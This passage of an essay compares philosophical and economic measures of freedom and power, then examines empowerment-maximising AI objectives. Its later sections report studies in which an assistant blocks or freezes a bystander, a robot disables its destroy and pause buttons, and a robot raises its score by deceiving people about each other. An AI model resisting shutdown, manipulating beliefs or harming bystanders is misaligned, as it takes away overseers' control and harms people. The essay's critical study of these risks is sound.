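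Of the 1.64-bit difference, 1 bit comes from the way the formula counts people, and would remain if each person had 1 bit in each place. The other 0.64 bits come from inequality. Ann is better off in the workshop and Ben in the garden, so scoring the places separately penalises two inequalities that cancel out over their whole lives. The individual figures do add across the two places here, and neither person interferes with the other. The population score does not add because it is meant to depend on how power is distributed between people, which a plain sum ignores.

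## Should power depend on what others would do or on what they could do?

Suppose Ben is too kind ever to turn off the master switch for Ann's lamp. Ann has 1 bit of empowerment if we predict his behaviour and 0 bits if we assume he does the worst he could. Which figure we should use depends on what we mean by power, and more evidence about Ben would not settle it, because both figures follow correctly from the same facts. Political philosophers have argued about cases like this since at least the 1990s, usually in terms of freedom.

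### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Liberals, in the sense used in this debate, think that people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices, which seems to make this slave free. Republicans, named after the Roman republic and not any modern party, think he is not free. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, quote the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney, who held that even a servant of "the best and gentlest man in the world" is a slave.

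Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of the republican view. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) defines a person as free to make a choice to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere with it. Anyone with such an ability dominates the person, even if they never use it. The slave of a kind master is better off than the slave of a cruel one, but both can act only with their master's permission.

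The definition allows some interference. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, repeats Pettit's example of someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet, telling the friend to return it only 24 hours after being asked. The friend interferes but does not dominate, because the drinker set the terms. A republican calculation therefore takes the worst case only over what other people can do outside the person's control.

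Control also has to come from outside the powerful person. A lock on the master switch counts, and so does a law that Ben has reason to obey even if he comes to dislike Ann. His affection for her doesn't count, and neither does a sincere belief that it would be wrong to leave her without light, since he could lose either.

### Probable and possible interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the liberal view. According to Simpson's summary, they and other critics argue that a liberal measure can capture everything valuable in the republican one if it includes the probability of interference over time, not just interference happening now. On such a measure, a master who may turn cruel next year reduces his slave's freedom today in proportion to that risk, and not at all if there is no risk.

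Pettit answers that a master may be unlikely to interfere and still be able to do so whenever he wants. He adds that people can't make themselves free by winning the favour of the powerful. If flattery lowers the chance of interference, a measure based on that chance implies that a slave can become freer by grovelling.

Critics often say that republicans ignore probability, but Lovett and Pettit deny this. They want a high probability of being left alone under *each* thing the other person might come to want, however unlikely he is to want it. In simplified form, let $p(w)$ be the probability that Ben has wish $w$, and let $n(w)$ be the probability that he leaves Ann alone if he does. The two views then come to

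$$F_{\text{liberal}} = \sum_w p(w)\,n(w), \qquad F_{\text{republican}} = \min_w n(w).$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance that Ben turns hostile, and that a hostile Ben always interferes unless a lock stops him. The lock works 95% of the time.

| | Liberal figure | Republican figure |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 0.99 | 0 |
| Lock | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

The lock raises the liberal measure of Ann's power by less than 0.01 and the republican measure by 0.95. Suppose there is only one lock, and another household, where the chance of hostility is 20%, also needs it. The lock would raise the liberal measure by 0.19 there, so a liberal would send it to that household. The republican measure would rise by 0.95 in either home, so it gives no reason to prefer one. This seems a clear advantage of the liberal measure for deciding who needs protection most urgently.

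Liberals can also account for some of the harm done by grovelling. Suppose Ben keeps the switch on only if Ann flatters him, and count each combination of light and flattery as a separate outcome. Without Ben, Ann could choose among four combinations, which is 2 bits. Ben's condition rules out light without flattery, leaving three combinations, or about 1.58 bits. Her empowerment based on Ben's predicted behaviour therefore falls, even though he never turns the light off.

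But if Ben asks for nothing, she still has all four combinations, and a liberal has to say that she has lost no freedom. Kramer accepts this. He imagines a gentle giant who lives alone but could overpower everyone nearby, and concludes that the giant dominates people without making them less free. Kramer and the philosopher Niko Kolodny think the master wrongs the slave through their unequal status, which may exist even if the slave knows that the master will never interfere.

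### When any group could combine

Simpson argues that the republican view makes freedom impossible, because groups that could control a person are everywhere, even if single masters are fairly rare. In his example, any two of three masters can control the slave together, but none can do so alone. Ann's lamp would work the same way if three housemates each had a switch and the lamp failed whenever at least two switches were off.

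If one housemate is hostile and has turned his switch off while the other two are kind, either of the kind ones could put out the light alone, so Ann depends on the goodwill of both. If all three are kind and all the switches are on, no single housemate can put out the light, but two together can. The table shows the least empowerment Ann could be left with.

| | If one housemate changes his mind | If two do |
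|---|---|---|
| One hostile, two kind | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All three kind | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Kolodny has suggested a test that corresponds to the middle column. A person has power over Ann if they would succeed in interfering with her if they wanted to, with everyone else's wishes held fixed. He offers this as the test republicans ought to use, but doesn't endorse it himself. By this test, nobody dominates Ann if all three housemates are kind.

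Simpson thinks the test overlooks powers that people have only together. For example, three officials may be able to launch a nuclear missile only by all turning their keys at the same instant. He therefore adds a second test, in which all the members of a group want to interfere and coordinate to do it. This corresponds to the right-hand column, where the housemates dominate Ann even if all of them are kind. In both rows she would be wise to stay on good terms with them. In the second row only their goodwill protects her, and Pettit says that is never enough.

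A more realistic case is a Dalit, a member of India's formerly "untouchable" castes, who draws water from a village well. Within living memory, mobs killed Dalits for this. Suppose everybody in the village has since rejected the caste system, so he no longer thinks about the danger. Only the villagers' convictions are different, and they could still attack him if they changed their minds.

Republicans can't ignore such groups, because their own theory relies on one. The state protects people from each other, but it could also dominate them. Pettit's solution is that the people can resist a government that stops answering to them. No citizen can do this alone, so they must hold this power together. Simpson turns this into a dilemma. If people who merely *could* combine have power, then every crowd able to overpower a person dominates that person. If they don't have power, then the people have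 no power over the state, and the state dominates everyone.

More protection would not help, because the protectors are people who could also band together. Someone with 100 neighbours has 4,950 possible pairs of attackers, not counting larger groups. Simpson concludes that people can be free only if other people's self-restraint counts as protection, which makes freedom depend partly on civic virtue.

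Christian List and Laura Valentini proposed "freedom as independence" as a position between the two camps. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) reject it for a similar reason in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*. They argue that if the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree, then unfreedom is everywhere and the ideal can't be achieved.

### Counting only groups that are ready to act

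Lovett and Pettit reply that most groups of people who could combine are not yet able to do anything together. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her successfully, but none could do it alone. Suppose two strangers among them both want to. They still can't act as a team unless each knows the other wants it, each knows the other knows, and both can see a plan, such as where and when to meet. Finding out whether someone else is willing is risky, because in a healthy society anybody who suggests such an attack is likely to end up isolated.

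Lovett and Pettit therefore count a group as dominating someone only if it is a "capable" team, whose members already have the shared awareness and the plan they would need to interfere, whether or not they currently want to. Suppose a Black customer enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells the newcomer to leave, the rest will help enforce it, so they dominate the newcomer even if nobody says a word. The customers in an ordinary café today could in theory throw out a stranger, but they don't dominate the stranger because they have no such understanding.

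The same distinction is meant to resolve the dilemma about the state. Citizens of a healthy democracy know that many others would join a protest against an unconstitutional government, and they have civic groups that could organise it. Someone who tried to recruit the same citizens against a randomly chosen individual would probably face opposition.

Ingham and Lovett model the idea as a small game. Let $v$ be how much Ben would value stopping Ann from doing something, and let $c$ be how much he would lose by stopping her. He interferes if $v > c$. To find out whether he dominates her, we vary $v$, which describes his wishes, and hold fixed $c$, which depends on his circumstances. Ben's kindness doesn't protect Ann from domination, because it only lowers $v$. A long prison sentence for interfering raises $c$ so much that only someone with a bizarrely strong wish to stop her would do it, and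 Ingham and Lovett think it is usually reasonable to ignore that possibility. For a group to dominate her, it must also be true that its members would coordinate if each of them cared enough.

This gives republicans a way to treat the master and the neighbour differently even if both are equally unlikely to interfere. A passing wish is enough for a master to interfere, while a neighbour who faces prison would need an extreme one. But somebody still has to decide how extreme a wish must be before we ignore it. Moen (*Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, 2023) finds the republican requirement of protection too vague to settle whether republican freedom is possible.

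The reply succeeds against Simpson's claim that everybody is always dominated, because strangers in a café lack the means to act together. It works less well for small groups who live together. Ann's three housemates could agree on a plan over breakfast. Her republican figure is 1 bit until they agree and 0 afterwards, yet she has nearly as much reason to be careful the day before. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave in such a case may have good reason for fear, but they trace it to the probability that the masters will *become* able to interfere, which in their view isn't domination. So a person who isn't dominated may still need to flatter others, and the explanation depends partly on probability, which Pettit's theory was supposed to do without.

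Lovett and Pettit's defence of popular control also depends on whom the people might turn against. A public ready to resist its government may be hard to mobilise against a random individual but easy to mobilise against an unpopular minority, as the Southern café shows. Lovett and Pettit expect governments to prevent this by making it harder for hostile groups to cooperate.

### How economists fill in the others

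Economists who study freedom of choice used to measure it by a person's set of available options. In 1994, Prasanta Pattanaik pointed out that when people interact, what each can choose depends on what the others choose, so nobody has a clearly defined set of options (cited in Rommeswinkel 2021, *Measuring Freedom in Games*). The measures proposed since then need an assumption about what the others do.

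Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, deliberately leaves out other people's preferences. He sees no reason why your freedom should change if only your neighbours' wishes change and everybody's options stay the same. He calls this *ex ante* freedom and contrasts it with *ex post* freedom, which one would judge by the equilibria of the game once everyone's preferences are known. *Ex post* freedom therefore depends on what self-interested others would do, rather than on what they could do.

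Bervoets then characterises two ways to rank situations. The Max criterion ranks them by the best outcome the person could reach if the others cooperated, and the MaxMin criterion by the best outcome the person can guarantee. Suppose a non-smoker likes to see his companion enjoy an occasional cigarette but hates a room full of smoke. He can choose between a town whose only restaurant bans smoking and one whose only restaurant has a smoking area. Max favours the second town, since the companion might smoke just a little, and MaxMin favours the first, since the companion might smoke a lot. Bervoets considers Max too naive to be a proper measure of freedom and finds MaxMin more acceptable, but he objects that each judges a whole situation by a single outcome.

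*Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes*, a later paper by Bervoets, proposes a criterion called CardMin, which uses no preferences. It counts the different outcomes that could follow each of the person's actions and takes the lowest count, with a lower number meaning more control. On the two-button counter, each of Ann's actions could lead to two displays, so the lowest count is two. With a lamp of her own, each action has one certain result, so the lowest count is one and she has more control. But CardMin doesn't reflect the effect of the master switch. If Ann turns her own switch off, darkness is certain whatever Ben does, so the lowest count is still one, as it would be if he had no switch.

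Rommeswinkel goes by expected behaviour instead. His measure of freedom is the mutual information between what people in a given role do and what happens to them. With base-2 logarithms it is

$$F = \sum_s \theta(s) \sum_x \rho(x \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{\rho(x \mid s)}{\rho(x)},$$

where $\theta(s)$ is how often people in the role follow strategy $s$, $\rho(x \mid s)$ is the probability that it leads to outcome $x$ when the others behave as expected, and $\rho(x)$ is the overall probability of that outcome. Empowerment instead takes the largest value that any $\theta$ would give.

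The difference matters in his main example, the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. Drivers often told Black passengers to give up their seats to white ones. Those who yielded had to stand, and those who refused were arrested and could lose their jobs. White passengers could stand or stay seated as they liked. Passengers in both groups therefore had two outcomes to choose from, so each had 1 bit of empowerment. If one Black passenger in a thousand refused and three white passengers in ten chose to stand, Rommeswinkel's formula gives Black passengers about 0.01 bits of freedom and white passengers about 0.88.

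(His own calculation covers all passengers together and treats race as a lottery. The result is not the average of the figures for the two groups, because race partly determines what happens to a passenger whatever they choose.)

He also uses the example to argue for including behaviour. The law did not require passengers to yield to one another, so a list of legal actions would leave out what the drivers did. A list of everything physically possible would include a passenger building her own vehicle. The weakness of the measure is that the figure would be zero both if everybody stood because they enjoyed standing and if everybody were too frightened to sit.

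In *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, Sher (2018) describes each person as choosing from a menu of lotteries, because the others choose at the same time. If Ben tosses a coin to choose his move on the counter, Ann's menu has two lotteries, one with an even chance of 0 or 1 and the other with an even chance of 1 or 2. Sher gives such a menu an instrumental value, which depends on what people might prefer, and an intrinsic value for the freedom itself. The odds in each lottery come from the other people's behaviour, so if Ben is kindly, Ann can choose between certain light and certain darkness.

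Philosophers also discuss *specific freedom*, the freedom to do one particular thing. One way to measure it is the probability that nobody would prevent you if you tried. Ann's freedom to light the lamp that three housemates can block is 1 if they are all kind and 1/2 if each sets his switch by tossing a coin. In a summary for general readers, Sher mentions a related idea from the study of voting, Banzhaf power, which is the probability that one person's vote decides the result when everyone else votes at random. Each housemate's Banzhaf power over the lamp is 1/2, since his switch matters only if exactly one of the other two is off. His power is the same however kind he is, because the calculation does not use anybody's wishes.

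The measures give different verdicts on the original case of Ann, who likes light, and Ben, who has a master switch he never touches.

| Measure | What Ben is assumed to do | Verdict on Ann's lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Max | Whatever suits her best | As good as having no master switch |
| MaxMin | Whatever suits her least | As bad as having no lamp |
| CardMin | Anything he can | As good as having no master switch |
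| Rommeswinkel | What he is expected to do | Up to 1 bit, depending on how she uses it |
| Sher | What he is expected to do | A free choice between light and dark |

### Forecasts, security and relationships

If Ann wants to know whether she can finish a painting tonight, she needs to predict what Ben will do, and what he could do in theory is irrelevant. His habits are good evidence if her plans won't change what he does. If they will, for instance because he might start charging for the light once she depends on it, she should work out his best response instead.

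If she is deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease that leaves him in control of the master switch, she should care about what he could do. He may fall out with her or sell the house to somebody less kind, and a forecast of his wishes ten years ahead is of little use. A worst-case figure also shows what a lock would add. But the figure would be zero for every lease she could sign, and so no help in choosing, unless it excludes actions that outside controls already prevent and coordinated action by groups that have no means of acting together.

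Judging the relationship between Ann and Ben takes more than one figure. The difference between her predicted and her worst-case figures looks like a natural measure of his power over her, and Li and Dennis used a one-step version of it for teams of AI agents. It is 1 bit for a kindly Ben but, as with their measure, 0 for a cruel Ben who already does his worst, although he is just as much her master. A better measure is the whole range that he controls,

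$$D = \max_q E(q) - \min_q E(q),$$

where $E(q)$ is Ann's empowerment when Ben follows policy $q$. This is 1 bit whether he is kind or cruel, and 0 if somebody locks the switch in the "on" position. It has a flaw of its own, which is that it also counts favours. A rich neighbour who could buy Ann three more lamps has a large range, though few people would say that he dominates her by not giving her presents.

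We should calculate the range in both directions. With the master switch, Ben controls 1 bit of Ann's empowerment and she controls none of his. With the counter, each can leave the other with 1 bit by staying idle or 0.5 bits by tossing a coin, so they depend on each other equally. If the concern is status, as Kolodny believes, this comparison matters more than either person's own figure. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) notes that Kolodny treats the absence of subordination as an ideal without linking it closely to freedom.

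Even then, the two philosophers disagree about the kindly master. According to Lovett and Pettit, Kolodny thinks that a powerful person's firm resolve not to interfere is enough to prevent subordination. They insist that no such resolve can prevent domination. The range can show that Ben is in a position to be Ann's master, but not whether his restraint makes that acceptable.

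## What follows for an AI system told to protect many people's power?

A poor assumption about Ben produces wrong figures even if someone uses them only to describe a situation. If an AI system acts to raise the figures, the assumption also shapes its behaviour, because the system will choose whatever actions score best under that assumption.

### A lamp each, or one between them

Suppose an AI can either give Ann and Ben a lamp each or connect both their switches to a single staircase lamp, which is on only when the switches differ. The AI adds up their empowerment for each arrangement and chooses the one with the higher total.

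| What each figure assumes about the other person | A lamp each | One shared lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour that the person knows | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Coin tosses that the person can't see | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Worst case, unseen | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Equilibrium of empowerment seekers, unseen | 2 bits | 0 to 1 bit |

In the first row, the AI is indifferent and might choose the shared lamp to save the price of a bulb. In the second and third rows, it would pay a lot for the second lamp. The last row has a range because there are many equilibria. If Ann tosses a coin, Ben has no influence whatever he does, so he has no reason to prefer one policy to another. If Ben leaves his switch alone, Ann has 1 bit of empowerment, and if he tosses a coin too, neither has any.

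The first assumption causes more trouble if the AI can add wiring. Suppose it gives each person a switch for each of the two lamps, and a lamp is on when its two switches differ. Anyone who knows the other's switch positions now controls both lamps, so each person has 2 bits and the total is 4. In a building with ten people and ten lamps, connecting everyone to every lamp in this way would raise the total from 10 bits to 100, although ten lamps can never display more than 10 bits. The AI would have raised the total by making everybody able to interfere with everybody else. Under the second assumption, the same wiring scores zero, so the AI would keep people's equipment separate even where sharing would let them do more together.

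### Helping a user at a bystander's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests what happens when an AI raises one person's empowerment while another person is present. The experiments take place in Disempower-Grid, a simulated five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and bystander each plan a path to a goal, get 1 point for reaching it, and then receive a new goal in a random open cell. An AI assistant learns by trial and error how to move the boxes, and its reward depends only on the user. Each layout is random but starts with boxes around the user and a clear route for the bystander.

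One version of the assistant is rewarded for the user's empowerment and doesn't know anybody's goal. To estimate that empowerment, the program tries each of the user's possible actions while everyone else, including the assistant, acts at random. Everyone, including the user, then acts at random for two more steps. After many repetitions, the program calculates how much the user's final position reveals about their first action. This estimate differs from the paper's definition of empowerment, which uses the actual policies of the user, the assistant and the bystander. The program treats a bystander who is walking towards a goal as if they were wandering at random.

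A second version, called goal inference, is rewarded for getting the user to their current goal.

After training, the experimenters added up the bystander's estimated empowerment over an episode and compared it with the total when the assistant acted at random. They counted a layout as a case of disempowerment if the trained assistant left the bystander with less. The baseline is therefore an assistant that moves boxes around for no reason, rather than no assistant. Each row below covers 100 layouts, with standard errors of up to 5 percentage points.

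| What the assistant can do | Disempowerment when maximising user empowerment | Disempowerment under goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, it disempowered the bystander less often if it could move any box, so a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. This ability may have given it more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

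In the layouts with the worst disempowerment, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it, since freeing the bystander didn't help the user. An assistant with the power to freeze used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

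The experimenters think the random assumption explains why freezing led to so much more disempowerment under goal inference. In their view, an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise to eliminate, while one maximising empowerment already expects random movements and has less reason to suppress them. This may be right, but on the two-button counter the same assumption gives an AI a reason to freeze the bystander. Ann has 0.5 bits of empowerment if Ben acts at random and 1 bit if he is motionless, so an AI could double her empowerment by holding him still. On the grid, freezing the bystander might clear the user's path or leave an obstacle in it. The experiments did not vary the assumption about the bystander, so they can't show whether it explains the difference.

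The paper also proves a theorem about when disempowerment must occur. Suppose the trained assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the random one does, by an amount $\eta$ over the whole episode, and each such choice costs the bystander at least $\delta_B$. If everything else the assistant does gives back at most $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$, the bystander ends up worse off whenever

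$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}.$$

This is almost a tautology, since the bystander loses if the losses exceed the gains. But it shows that the bystander can lose without any ill will, and that the outcome depends on the assistant's choices as well as on the layout.

### Serving both people

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, but it lowered the user's reward overall. The 106 came from a set of 110 layouts in which each person had to pick up a key before entering their goal, so disempowerment was much more common there than in the random layouts. In one layout the paper shows in detail, the user's empowerment fell too, though both people still did better than with a random assistant.

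Equal weights are only one possible choice, and the experimenters say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. With many bystanders, the assistant would have to know what actions each of them can take.

The estimate assumes random behaviour, so this objective corresponds to the second row of the lamp table. It rewards the assistant for keeping people out of each other's way but gives no credit for what they could do only by coordinating.

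### Promises, norms and predicted mistakes

An AI that calculates Ann's power is itself one of the "others" in that calculation. It can choose its own behaviour, though not Ben's, and Heitzig and Potham derive several consequences of this for a robot meant to softly maximise their long-term score of human power. The robot prefers better actions without always taking the best, in case the score is wrong. The score protects people with little power. If $\xi = 1$ and two people have 1 bit each, nothing the robot gives one of them can make up for taking the other's only bit. With a plain sum, giving the first person one extra bit would make up for it.

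In Proposition 9, Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can bind itself in advance to any definite plan for dealing with one perfectly rational person. The person thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out, and the person's goals don't depend on whether it commits. They prove that a robot that fully maximises the score can do no better than commit to the plan it would have followed anyway. Because the robot's behaviour is unchanged, the person could act as before and do equally well, but knowing the plan usually lets them do better. Every chance of reaching a goal therefore stays the same or rises, so the score does too.

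A complete plan would usually be too complicated to communicate. Heitzig and Potham suggest that if the robot has only a few buttons to offer, it could group the person's possible goals and label each button with the plan that best suits one group.

In the button example from Heitzig and Potham's earlier version, the robot would gain just as much by committing if people expected random reactions as it would if they expected the worst, because in both cases they couldn't otherwise tell the buttons apart.

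The proof works only if there is one person. If Ben is present, he also learns the robot's plan and may change his behaviour in ways that hurt Ann. The proposition therefore doesn't show that a robot serving many people would always choose to be transparent.

Norms are useful for a similar reason, because they make people predictable. In the earlier version's example, a robot shares a road with people who drive on the right because they expect others to. The robot also drives on the right, to avoid collisions that would reduce people's power. If it meets a single driver with no habit either way, it can commit to either side, and the driver will follow. Heitzig and Potham expect this behaviour but do not prove it in general.

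They also say that a simple empowerment-maximising robot would ignore norms. That is true if the robot treats other people as idle or random when it calculates empowerment, but not if it predicts their behaviour. On the counter, the convention about who presses for a 1 raised each person's empowerment from 0.5 to 0.54 bits, so an empowerment maximiser would have a small reason to support it.

The robot's predictions about the person whose power it is calculating also matter. If that person sometimes chooses badly, a very long menu can lower their power. Suppose the person is always $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to choose the right option as any one wrong option. At $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has six options, and the person picks the right one about 60% of the time. Empowerment ignores such mistakes, so adding options always increases it. The robot would also ask a person who errs 10%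 of the time to confirm an order once before carrying it out, if the person is fairly patient.

Predictions also affect whether people can switch the robot off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most cases it keeps the pause button but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help for good. But in one simulation, where the robot's help raises a person's baseline power from 90 to 100 units, the robot keeps the pause button only if it expects the person to press the button less than about one time in eleven. So the robot is most likely to disable the button when it expects people to use it. This seems a serious drawback in a system meant to protect human control, particularly if people want to pause the robot because its model of them is wrong.

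### When false beliefs raise the score

The robot may also gain by misleading people about each other. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper illustrates this with the game in which two people each cooperate or defect. Suppose the robot can decide what each person believes about the other. The scores below use $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$.

| What the robot leads them to believe | What they do | Chances of success | Population score |
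|---|---|---|---|
| Each thinks the other will defect | Both cooperate | 3/4 and 3/4 | −1.83 |
| Each has a correct belief | One defects, one cooperates | 1 and 1/3 | −3.32 |
| Each thinks the other will cooperate | Both defect | 1/6 and 1/6 | −6.17 |

The robot does best by falsely convincing each person that the other will defect. The paper suggests that the higher total chance of success might justify the deception, and the 2026 version leaves open whether such manipulation is undesirable. It may be undesirable because people misled about each other can't decide for themselves whether they want this outcome. It also leaves the person who would have succeeded for certain by defecting worse off.

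As a possible remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose penalizing the robot when people's beliefs about others' behaviour diverge from its model's predictions, to discourage lies and encourage it to share its model. They don't work out how large the penalty should be. If we use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, each person in the first row is 1 bit away from the truth. The deception raises the score by 1.49 bits, so a penalty above about 0.75 per bit of divergence would outweigh the gain.

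Even a large penalty would leave two problems. The penalty compares people's beliefs with the robot's predictions, so if the predictions are wrong, the robot has a reason to spread its mistakes. It also doesn't stop the robot from choosing between equilibria. If the robot tells both people that Ann will defect and Ben will cooperate, neither has a reason to do anything else, and the announcement comes true. The same would happen if it named Ben as the defector. Neither announcement is a lie, but by choosing one the robot decides who succeeds for certain and who has a 1/3 chance.

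### What other assumptions would reward

Heitzig and Potham do not work out how their robot would behave if it calculated everyone's power in the worst case or in equilibrium, so the comparison that follows is an inference from the examples.

If the robot computed each person's power by assuming that others do their worst, it would gain nothing by deceiving people about each other. In the game above, either person can guarantee a 1/3 chance by cooperating, whatever they believe, and the score is −4.17 in every row. Norms would also be worthless, since a worst-case opponent ignores them. The robot would be rewarded for physically protecting and separating people. It would assign no value to a zebra crossing, which a malicious driver can ignore, but a high value to a footbridge. It would prefer two small private strongboxes to a large one that needs both people's keys. Taken far enough, this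 would leave people safe but isolated, and able to do few of the things that require relying on each other.

If the score uses equilibrium figures, people's beliefs about each other are correct by definition, so again a lie could not raise it. But the robot would have a strong incentive to influence which equilibrium people reach, including by changing their options. If it made defection impossible, both people would cooperate and the score would rise from −3.32 to −1.83, the same score the other robot achieves by lying. The worst-case robot would also gain from this restriction, because each person could then count on a chance of 3/4. Each person in this example has only one goal, so they lose nothing else when the option disappears. If people had more varied goals, the robot would have to weigh the loss of the option against the gain in predictability.

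A robot could also combine prediction with a limited worst case. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot assume a small chance that it will stop working, or become corrupted and start reducing people's power. Planning for a breakdown should discourage it from making people too dependent on its help. The same approach could extend to people, as with the housemate who turns off Ann's lamp one time in ten.

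Heitzig and Potham show that the robot would usually divide money or other resources equally between two people, unless power rises steeply enough with the amount a person has. This result assumes that each person's power depends only on their own share. If Ben could spend his share on a master switch for Ann's lamp, an equal split might leave her with no power. Heitzig and Potham did not investigate how people affect each other's power, and they call for combining game theory with empirical work on how imperfectly rational people behave.

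### The evidence so far

The experiment in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper involved one robot and one person, who was behind a locked door on a small grid. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can lead a robot to help someone without knowing the person's goal. Because the experiment included only one person, it could not test the predictions about norms, false beliefs or the division of power.

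The 2026 paper promises a companion paper on estimating the measures in large environments and testing the approach, but it seems not to have appeared by early December 2026. The later work by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also includes only one human and leaves the case of several people as an extension.

One example gives another reason not to have an AI simply maximise empowerment, even for one person. A robot chooses between two arrangements for a person with four possible goals. It can let the person control a board of seven toggles but block all four goals, or it can freeze the toggles and let the person reach any goal. With the toggles, the person can flip one or none at each of three steps, which gives $3 \times \log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment. With the goals, the person can reach one of the four at one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits. A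 robot maximising empowerment would therefore choose the toggles, leaving the person unable to reach any of their goals.

Goal-attainment power avoids this mistake, but only if the list of possible goals is sensible. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this kind of power could manipulate which goals go on the list, and say they study the problem in a companion manuscript. They also advise against training a system on their proposed check of how often users get what they pursue, because a system rewarded for its own measurements has an incentive to corrupt them.
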